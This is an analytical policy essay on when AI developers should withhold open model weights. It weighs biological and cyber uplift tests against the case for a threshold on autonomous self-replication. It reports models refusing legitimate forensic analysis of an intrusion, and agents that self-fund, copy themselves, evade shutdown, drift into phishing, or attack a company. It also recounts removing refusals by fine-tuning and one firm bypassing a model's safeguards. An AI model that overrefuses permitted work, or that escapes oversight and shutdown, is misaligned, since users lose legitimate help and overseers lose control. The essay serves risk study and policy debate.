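SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran its own tests and found that on average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, suggesting a modest advance over freely available models. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI's own follow-up found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These two releases therefore changed the estimate of how much risk gpt-oss would add. Wallace and colleagues accept that absolute risk must count as well, because small additions can accumulate.

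In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional challenges slightly, within the margin of error. Other methods, such as letting the model choose among several possible next actions, added four points at most. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. Somebody searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system probably could not do so unnoticed. No model solved any of the five simulated networks unaided. The paper implies some success with hints, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports none.

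OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the high level in either the biological or the cyber domain, even after fine-tuning, and the company published the weights.

Supporters of uplift thresholds also argue that these domains deserve special attention because specialised fine-tuning can raise the relevant skills after release. The gpt-oss results support this only in part. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, browsing rarely helped, and cybersecurity training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple.

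### The category OpenAI left out

Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for OpenAI's third tracked category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was "not close to high capability" there and they thought incremental fine-tuning was unlikely to raise its agentic skill by much. OpenAI had already trained the model on many software and research tasks, so the researchers expected an outsider to find little hidden ability. A model reaches the high level if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

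OpenAI did run its usual self-improvement tests on both the model it planned to release and the version without refusals. In one test, where models try to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, gpt-oss scored two percentage points below the closed model o4-mini.

Self-improvement is also only part of what an autonomy threshold would cover. By then, OpenAI tracked neither replication nor long-range autonomy, so even complete tests of its tracked categories would not have covered those abilities.

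The cyber results provide some support for OpenAI's view of fine-tuning. When gpt-oss failed, it was usually because of general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Training on cyber challenges did not fix these weaknesses, so similar training on research tasks might not have fixed them either. But OpenAI learned this about cybersecurity by running the experiment, and had thought beforehand that there was a plausible chance fine-tuning would bring the model to the high level. It guessed the opposite about self-improvement and did not test that guess.

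The claim that open models are far from the high level has held up less well. In April 2026, Muse Spark came close to Meta's mark for software engineering but fell well short on research tasks. By July, Meta could not rule out a high cyber rating for the updated version. Meta's levels differ from OpenAI's, and these models were closed when Meta tested them. Still, general weaknesses as an agent held gpt-oss back in cybersecurity, and Meta's cyber result suggests that newer models have overcome some of them. Meta has since published the weights of a related model. A developer cannot justify a release in late 2026 by citing OpenAI's 2025 judgement about gpt-oss.

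The evidence on fine-tuning is less clear. Between its April and July versions, Muse Spark nearly doubled its success rate on the test of overcoming constraints. Agentic skill can therefore rise quickly when a large developer keeps working on a model, but an attacker with OpenAI's assumed budget might not be able to do the same, so OpenAI's expectation about incremental fine-tuning may still be right.

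Agents have also begun to do laboratory work, which makes it harder to separate uplift from autonomy. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Technicians at Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran the laboratory, still had to step in when the model was given new reagents and specified a negative volume of water. They ran the experiments at a slightly larger volume, according to Scientific American. The work suggests that a model's usefulness to an unskilled person will depend increasingly on what the model can do for that person, which a test that measures only the quality of its advice would miss. The experiments did not test whether GPT-5 could acquire resources of its own.

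### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to comment on its method. They made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI says it acted on 11.

METR describes its part as deliberately narrow. Recommendations had to propose additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its published account, and it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request. METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

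METR submitted 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but the figures in METR's summary add up to eight. OpenAI made some substantial changes, such as adding training material closer to ProtocolQA, rerunning the models on a corrected version of that test, and separating failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

The urgent recommendation from METR that OpenAI only partly met was to set clear criteria for when a model counts as high capability, such as which expert scores it must beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process, and later said that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

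The omission matters because o3 had already beaten the expert mark on three of the four biology tests in use, so a model's rating might depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it provided a safety signal that no other test did. The company publishes expert marks for individual tests, and it calls one of them, the 36.4 per cent for unpublished protocols, an indicative threshold. But outsiders cannot tell which combination of results would have stopped the release. They may therefore be unable to check a developer's verdict even when an uplift threshold is measurable in principle.

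METR also noted that the review did not consider what a better-funded actor might do, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. The gap may be wider for autonomy, because many businesses have ordinary commercial reasons to train more capable agents.

### The novice laboratory trial

The biology tests measure how well a model answers questions, but not whether its answers help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of that second question. Of 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer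 of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors did not know which group had produced a sample.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus with a fluorescent marker. Four people with AI models managed this (5.2 per cent), against five without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. On growing cells alone, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which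 includes slightly lower success, no effect and more than a doubling.

The trial was also less sensitive than planned. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

These results complicate the argument that uplift is the measurable quantity, because tests done at a computer give a very different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. On a hard virology test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI 28 per cent, and recent models working alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Estimates of uplift thus range from none to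 fourfold, depending on whether participants have to carry out the experiment.

Defenders can reply that even this disappointing result changed forecasts of harm. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result. The median forecast was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Once they knew the outcome, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said it would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found 25 per cent success with AI and 5 per cent without. These are opinions about a rare event, but they connect a test result to a harm, and a developer could set a cut-off on that basis.

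Another reply is that the trial did not measure the worst case. Participants had only brief training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI's fine-tuning study did aim to measure the worst case, but it tested models on written questions and simulations, whereas the trial tested people using them.

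The models may also have improved since. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with a team from SecureBio and RAND to review the participants' conversations with the models, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This weakens the reassuring explanation that beginners fail because they lack hands-on experience that text can't supply. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, adds that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

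If so, the 2025 trial has limited value for judging a model released in late 2026, and somebody would have to repeat it. A post by one of the people who ran the trial, published by METR (2026), proposes repeating it about every six months to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model. According to the post, the first trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a leading biology benchmark, and finding skilled staff is the harder problem. But the proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds danger, and the post acknowledges that they can't do this for releases that nobody can roll back.

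Developers of open-weight models would have to run the trial before publishing the weights. Few would wait for one, since four new frontier models appeared while the first trial was running. Staged release would partly solve this, because a developer could run the trial while offering the model only through a hosted service.

### Acting on demonstrated risks first

Supporters of an uplift threshold also argue that developers have limited time before a release and should spend it on risks for which evidence exists. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own initiative or obtained materials for one. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because of a similar lack of evidence. Withholding a useful model over a danger that nobody has observed would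 certainly deprive people of its benefits and might not prevent any harm.

The argument works well for cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues cite reports of attackers using language models to write phishing messages and malicious code. It is weaker for biology. The largest trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, and nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with AI on the scale that Amodei fears. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices.

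Supporters could accept this and use a looser standard, under which a risk counts once a credible test could reveal it. Biology would qualify despite the trial's null result. Autonomy would also qualify if testers could measure resource acquisition and replication about as well as they now measure novice uplift, which the trial has shown they do not measure especially well.

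## The case for a separate autonomy threshold

Supporters of a separate autonomy threshold do not have to claim that anyone understands self-sustaining agents as well as biological attacks. Their claim is that a developer who tests only for uplift could publish a model whose main danger lies outside the tests. The argument has five premises:

1. People control a deployed agent because someone can watch it, cut its access or switch it off.
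2. Publishing the weights removes that someone permanently.
3. An agent that can earn money, rent computing power and restart itself no longer needs a continuing operator.
4. Such an agent can cause harm without a weapon or a skilled user, so an uplift test can miss it.
5. Whoever runs the model sets its goals, so limits trained into the model bind only the people who keep them.

If all five hold, developers should test whether a model could sustain itself and withhold the weights above some level of this ability, even if the model gives attackers little help.

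### Who can stop an agent

Switching an agent off is harder than the first premise suggests. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single button shuts down a powerful AI system, even one that a company hosts, because the system runs across many computers. Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency, according to Lieu's office. A company that had published a model's weights could shut down its own service, but not copies running elsewhere.

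Organisations that deploy agents also have some control over them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on resources and on the number of copies, limits on total spending, and the choice of a less capable model. But the caps work only while the organisation can enforce them. If an agent copied itself and evaded shutdown, the organisation might believe it had retired agents that were still running, a "shadow population" that nobody oversees. The paper puts this problem at the edge of what deployers can manage, and leaves it mostly to AI developers and safety researchers to work out which models can copy themselves and evade shutdown. That is a reason for developers to test for these abilities before release, since a hospital or small firm that downloads a model is unlikely to be able to.

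The premise is therefore broadly right, but it leaves out the cloud and payment firms that an agent depends on. These firms can also stop an agent, even after the weights are public.

### What publication removes

The second premise is too strong as worded. Publication ends the developer's control, but each person who downloads the model can switch off their own copy. After that, no one can act on all the copies at once. If a company found its hosted model renting servers unprompted, it could stop every instance itself. After an open release, each person running the model would have to hear about the problem and decide to act.

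The loss of central control is permanent, though. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that copies spread quickly after a release, and that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights spreading further if a developer had shared them with only a small group, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy.

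Publication alone still leaves each copy with an operator, so the argument depends on whether an agent could do without one.

### Agents that pay their own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider AI systems that could pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. They describe four levels of independence:

- **Tool-assisted:** A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and money, and can end the agent by closing them.
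- **Self-funding:** The agent controls its own money and breaks even. Over a day or a week, its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. It still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has.
- **Replicating:** The agent starts copies on other machines. It persists if new copies start faster than others can close them.
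- **Adaptive:** The agent also revises its methods, tests the changes and keeps working when platforms change their rules.

The conditions for funding and for copying affect each other. An agent that only breaks even cannot pay to replace the copies it loses. If hosts close ten out of a hundred copies every day, the rest must earn enough surplus to start ten more, or the population shrinks. Each closure also removes a source of income. So as hosts get better at finding these agents, the agents have to be more profitable to maintain their numbers.

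Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. In one test built on freelance work, the best agents completed only 2.5 per cent of projects. But one profitable niche, or occasional profitable periods, could be enough for an agent to support itself. Running costs are also falling. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that one of its models can run continuously for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, and one user claims that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. These figures come from different systems and from people who benefit from favourable numbers, and one good week does not show that an agent can earn a steady income. Still, they suggest that a small agent might not need to earn much to break even.

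Some deployers would keep control of their agents because they want the profits. If all the copies share one fund, the deployer can hinder them by emptying it. The deployer doesn't have that control if each copy keeps its own operating money and sends back a share of the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect both arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do. The third premise thus describes something that some future agents might do, and nobody can say when. This uncertainty doesn't weaken the argument for a release threshold, because developers have to set the threshold before a model reaches it.

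### Harm outside the uplift tests

Uplift tests do not measure what an agent does when nobody is directing it. Some cover relevant skills; Meta, for example, asks whether a model could open accounts and move money for a scammer. The clearest gap is legitimate paid work. A model that wrote good software for paying clients but knew little virology and could not break into a network would pass the usual tests, and it might still be able to pay for its own servers.

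The harm such an agent would do is less clear. Qu and colleagues think that an agent seeking steady revenue might find that spam, phishing or other illicit business pays better than legal work, and drift into it even if its deployer meant no harm. It could also hire people to act in the physical world. Some harms would not involve fraud or violence. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a hypothetical automated tax-filing service whose owner nobody can identify. Its income might go untaxed, so it could undercut competitors and gradually displace them. All these harms are much smaller than the thousands of deaths that companies use to define severe harm, unless a very large number of agents cause them.

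Barnett also argues that releasing autonomous models would narrow what governments could do later. He describes a plan in which governments ban training runs above a set size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres, while people go on using existing models. The plan works because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so policing training is much easier than policing use. Once a catastrophically dangerous model is public, governments would also have to find and monitor the small clusters that could run it. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm, substantially help to build other systems that could, or become capable of either through modification. If the model were also capable of ARA, he thinks stopping it could be extraordinarily difficult. Of the fifteen routes he lists, he rates only five as almost impossible to reverse,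 and the release of autonomous models is one of them.

To show how extreme a late response might have to be, Barnett cites a paper from the research organisation RAND. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three last resorts:

- **Nuclear explosions in space:** Their electromagnetic pulses could damage electronics on the ground. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Buildings weaken the pulse, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed, and other nuclear states could mistake the detonations for a first strike.
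- **A global internet shutdown:** This would severely disrupt essential services and probably would not work completely, because the network has so many alternative routes.
- **Another AI that hunts the first:** This remains speculative, and people might lose control of the hunter as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so preventing the situation is paramount. But he considers only an AI that has spread, or probably will spread, around the world and that threatens human well-being and the continuity of government. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which might be enough against a few agents that fund themselves with freelance work. The RAND paper therefore shows how few options there would be in the worst case, but not that autonomy alone would lead to that case, and Barnett does not claim that it would.

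The better argument for a separate threshold is that autonomy would make a dangerous model much harder to withdraw. Applying stricter uplift thresholds to autonomous models may not be enough, because people can keep modifying a model after release. Someone could add a dangerous skill to a model that already sustains itself, when it is too late for the developer to take the weights back.

### One deployer among thousands

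The fifth premise is the most secure, because users can train away a model's refusals and they write its instructions. For example, if a developer trained a model to ask permission before spending money, a deployer could train it to stop asking. Qu and colleagues assume that agents pursue goals people have given them, such as long-term survival or sustained revenue, and do not rewrite those goals. Under that assumption, the argument does not depend on the disputed idea that models will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

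Filtering the training data is harder to reverse, but it suits knowledge that few customers need. A self-sustaining agent would rely on writing software, managing servers and dealing with clients, all skills that customers want. A developer could hardly filter them out and still have a useful product.

A small chance of recklessness adds up when many people have the model. Suppose each deployer independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of letting a self-sustaining agent loose. Among 10,000 deployers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 63 per cent. Among 50,000, it is more than 99 per cent. The one-in-10,000 figure is illustrative, but popular open models have millions of downloads.

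Some people would deliberately deploy AI agents that run on their own. Developers have already built Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project in which agents reproduce and compete. Qu and colleagues consider such projects fragile because most have only one way of making money. They expect some deployers to be motivated by profit and others by open-ended experimentation, ideology or malice. A careless deployer might leave an agent running on its own simply by setting no spending limit and losing interest.

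One deployer is enough only if one agent can establish a lasting population. If hosts shut down copies faster than new ones start, the agent dies out and someone else has to deploy another. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players shut down a rogue AI's servers around the world, but took several months to do it properly. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone. The result depends on how capable the players assumed the AI to be, so it is not evidence of what a real agent could do.

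Growth is another reason to worry about the least careful deployer. One agent might stop at ten copies because its deployer set a cap, while an equally able agent spends all its surplus on more copies. If the second starts with one copy and doubles every month, it overtakes the first in the fourth month and has 1,024 copies after ten months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds that copies which earn more, avoid detection better or resist interference will displace the others. The population would become more evasive without anyone designing it to, because hosts would remove the copies that were easiest to find. Ownerless agents would also have an advantage over agents with owners because their income would be untaxed.

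Growth at that rate would need a steady supply of customers and chips. Agents competing for the same freelance jobs would push down their own pay, and a larger population would be easier to notice. Agents with known owners could borrow money, sign contracts and use services that turn away anonymous customers. The argument makes it likely that the ownerless agents that survive will be the unrestrained ones, but it is less convincing that they would outgrow the agents that companies run openly.

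### Is this just misuse?

Critics can object that someone has to launch the agent, so the law can treat the launch as ordinary misuse and punish that person. Courts already look for the people behind software. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Fagan thinks established property law could deal even with agents whose owners nobody can trace. If the agent's software were on a cloud provider's servers, the first party to gain access and take custody would become its owner and be responsible for its taxes and conduct. Governments or charities could pay a bounty if the agent was not otherwise worth capturing.

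The objection holds in most cases. A court order or a closed account can stop an agent that has a known owner and a single host, and the risk of being sued should make many deployers more careful.

Legal accountability works less well when nobody can find an AI agent's owner. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-author Andrew Koh find no system in place for identifying and registering AI agents. They describe holding agents accountable either by tying each one to a legally responsible human or by giving it legal personhood and assets that could pay for the damage. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also treats harm by an AI with no identifiable owner as a gap that the law should fix.

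Open-source projects have already run into a small version of the problem. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), an autonomous agent submitted code to the charting library matplotlib, which rejected it under an existing ban. The mathematics library SymPy had no rule for a contribution with no human behind it and had not adopted one by May 2026. Only two of the six projects the paper compares had rules for autonomous agents. The paper also finds that the EU AI Act, which divides duties between the providers and deployers of AI systems, cannot settle a case in which the deployer is itself an agent.

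Better identification would help, but mostly after the harm. Punishing the deployer would not stop copies that no longer depended on that person, and taking custody of one copy would leave the others running. Qu and colleagues propose freezing or seizing an agent's funds while keeping the people who enable or profit from it liable. This is more promising because it could stop the agent as well as compensate victims, if the authorities can reach the money.

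### Can suppliers refuse?

A stronger objection is that even an agent with no operator has to buy computing power. Cloud companies can check customers' identities, look for unusual rental patterns and close accounts, and payment firms can refuse service. Grey and Segerie listed identity checks among the main barriers to autonomous replication in September 2025. If suppliers kept up these checks, society would have a way to stop agents without the developer's help, and publishing the weights would matter less.

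Qu and colleagues reply that such controls affect "prevalence, not existence". An agent could spread across several providers or countries, and some services accept payment from customers without a bank account. A human deployer could also supply whatever the agent could not obtain itself. Barnett's point that a few chips can run a frontier model strengthens the reply, since not all of those chips belong to cloud companies. Muse Spark Open, for example, can run on two desktop computers.

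Qu and colleagues accept that controls reduce prevalence. This is an important concession because the worst outcomes depend on large numbers of copies, and suppliers could keep the numbers low without catching every agent. Most AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, according to Barnett, so an agent that tried to grow quickly would probably have to rent from firms that governments can regulate. Qu and colleagues answer that early computer viruses and networks of hijacked computers also looked marginal and went on to have lasting effects. That is a good reason not to ignore even a few agents, but a capable AI model needs much better hardware than those programs, which could run on almost any computer.

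Governments could strengthen the suppliers' position. Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct chip purchases and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the hardware where it is easy to monitor. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual automated rental and adding costs or human checks where services need them. Until suppliers widely adopt such measures, a developer cannot count on them when publishing weights that will remain available for years. If suppliers do adopt them, an agent would need to be considerably more capable to sustain itself, and a developer could reasonably set a higher autonomy threshold.

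## The case against any fixed capability threshold

If better checks by cloud companies could justify a higher autonomy threshold, then the right threshold depends partly on conditions outside the model. Some critics argue that no capability threshold, for weapons or for autonomy, is enough to decide whether to release a model. Two equally capable models may call for different decisions if one already has free equivalents and the other doesn't. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get the capability another way, and more of them may be defenders than attackers. Defenders also need models as good as the ones attackers use. Release also has degrees, so a single line between publishing and withholding can lead developers to overlook better options in between.

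### Who has to wait

Daniel Commey works out the argument about delay mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A developer already has a model that is useful for attack and defence, and an imagined planner acting for society chooses one of four policies:

- controlled access through a hosted or gated service;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model before the developer publishes the weights;
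- open weights with default safeguards;
- open weights with minimal restrictions.

The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, training their own model on a hosted model's answers, or using a comparable foreign release. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack these options and attack when public access makes it easy. Defenders, the many maintainers and organisations that protect software, often have few resources.

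Each group's substitution rate is one divided by the average number of years it takes to find an adequate substitute. Suppose attackers need six months on average and defenders need two years. After a year of withholding, the attackers have an 86 per cent chance of having found a substitute, and the defenders have a 39 per cent chance. Publishing the weights would therefore help the defenders more if the model were equally useful to both groups. Commey calculates that the attackers would gain slightly more if it were five times as useful for attack.

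### The condition for withholding

A complete comparison must also count what release does for everyone else. In Commey's simplest version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the choice between controlled access and open release comes down to four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | A larger value favours |
|---|---|---|
| H | Yearly harm that sophisticated attackers would add if they had the model | Withholding |
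| s | Those attackers' substitution rate | Release |
| r | Discount rate, which sets how much less later harms and benefits count | Withholding |
| G | Yearly value of release's other effects: gains to users and defenders, minus extra opportunistic misuse and permanent losses | Release |

Rearranging his result gives a short condition. Withholding is better when

H × r ÷ (r + s) > G

Withholding the weights prevents a fraction r ÷ (r + s) of the harm the attackers would cause. This fraction is close to one if they would have to wait many years for a substitute and close to zero if they would have one next week.

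Suppose two models score the same on every test. Sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm a year with either one, and the other effects of releasing it are worth 30 units a year. The discount rate is 0.35, Commey's baseline. The first model has no close rival, and attackers would need five years to find a substitute (s = 0.2). Withholding it prevents 64 units of harm, more than the 30 units lost by not releasing it, so the developer should withhold it. The second model resembles another that is about to become public, so attackers would wait only six months (s = 2). Withholding it prevents only 15 units, so the developer should release it. Withholding and releasing break even when the wait is about 15 months. If attackers could do twice as much harm with the second model, withholding it would still only about break even.

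Opportunistic attackers can overturn this because they have almost no substitutes, so withholding blocks nearly all of their misuse. If that misuse and the permanent losses outweigh the benefits of release, G is negative and withholding is better however fast the sophisticated attackers move. If G is larger than H, release is always better.

The result also depends on the discount rate. At 0.35, a harm one year away counts for about 70 per cent of the same harm today, which is a steep discount for a decision that nobody can reverse. At 0.05, with the other numbers unchanged, withholding the first model would prevent only 20 units of harm, and releasing would be the better choice for both models. Commey tested thousands of combinations of his other assumptions but kept this rate fixed.

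### A coherent trigger but an incomplete rule

The example shows why Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Capability helps to determine H, so a high score is a sensible reason to tighten control. But a score does not measure how soon attackers would find a substitute or how many defenders would use the model. Zhang makes a related point about the harm itself in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), arguing that testers cannot interpret a capability result until they specify the attacker, including their skills, money, organisation and patience.

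Commey also ran a fuller version of the model, in which large gaps between attackers and defenders do disproportionate damage. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent, a defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Any of the four policies can be best under some assumptions, but the results don't establish which is best for a real release.

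Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to find a substitute and how much misuse only public release would enable. He cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that on cyber tasks, leading open-weight systems matched closed systems released four to seven months earlier. That suggests attackers would find substitutes quickly, but he warns that a gap between release dates is different from the time a particular attacker needs to find one.

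His alternative to a fixed rule is a review. A developer would estimate each group's access with and without release, give evidence for the estimates, and name the events that would reopen the decision, such as new foreign weights. This would be more accurate than a threshold if the estimates were good. But the developer would usually make them, and Commey shows that developers have incentives to get them wrong. Companies that sell hosted access profit from restriction whether or not it improves security, and companies that publish weights can gain customers while others bear the harm from misuse. A threshold fixed before the results are known is cruder, but it is harder for a developer to adjust in its own favor.

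Commey's model has a larger gap on autonomy because all its attackers and defenders are people. An agent that sustained itself without anyone's direction would belong to none of the three groups, so its harm would have to go into the one-time cost that Commey reserves for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. He accepts that if this cost is large enough, withholding the weights is best at any substitution rate. Supporters of an autonomy threshold can therefore accept the whole model and argue that this cost becomes very large once an AI system can sustain itself.

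Release decisions would have to account for substitutes. Commey counts the full cost of a release no matter how soon someone else publishes an equivalent model, which would overstate the cost if comparable agents were already running. A single developer's autonomy threshold might delay the open release of such models by only a few months unless its competitors adopted one too.

### The July 2026 letter

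Companies made the case about defenders in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The August version of the letter has about 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

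The signatories concede that open weights carry distinct risks but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses, as open-source software does. Closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against premature restrictions.

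An attack on Hugging Face that same month gives this argument some support. According to Commey, the company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but commercial models refused because the material looked like an attack. The company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and kept the evidence private by running it on its own machines. Nobody ran a matched comparison, so it is unclear how much the open model helped, and Commey notes that public weights would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

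Hosted access can also disappear. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A defender who had built a service on those models would have lost it overnight.

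This does not settle whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use the same weights, and a repair protects people only after they install it. OpenAI signed the letter, yet on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports his warning along with contrary evidence from US and British government testers. They found that Kimi K3, then a leading open model, never achieved the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploitation tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

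### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei responded for Anthropic within days, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Amodei opposed this too, arguing that legitimate American businesses are not the people most likely to misuse a model.

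Amodei disagreed with the signatories about security. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence would take years. He proposed mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against companies that copy models by large-scale distillation.

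Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open models would increase demand for the chips, computing or services that many signatories sell. Amodei's proposal also needs a capability line, because someone must decide which models are "sufficiently capable" to test and which capabilities count as dangerous. He did not specify either, or what should happen to an open model that fails.

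The signatories do not discuss agents that run without an operator. In their security argument, they assume that attackers and defenders choose to use a model. Defenders could use open models to investigate a runaway agent, as Hugging Face did after OpenAI's agents attacked it using an unreleased model. But the cloud and payment firms that could cut off a self-sustaining agent need reliable identity checks more than another copy of the model. The signatories' preference for demonstrated harms is also a problem here, because the first clear demonstration might come from an agent nobody could recall.

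Amodei's alignment tests are more relevant to the problem, but he did not mention resource acquisition or replication. A model might pass alignment tests, which measure its tendencies, and still be able to sustain itself if a later owner told it to.

Neither side explains who would notice an open-weight model acting autonomously after release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the security company Mindgard bypassed the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an earlier open model, which then created a less restricted assistant. Mindgard suggested that such an agent could spawn a swarm of others. This was theoretical, but if it happened on a user's own machines, the developer would not see it.

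### Tiers of access

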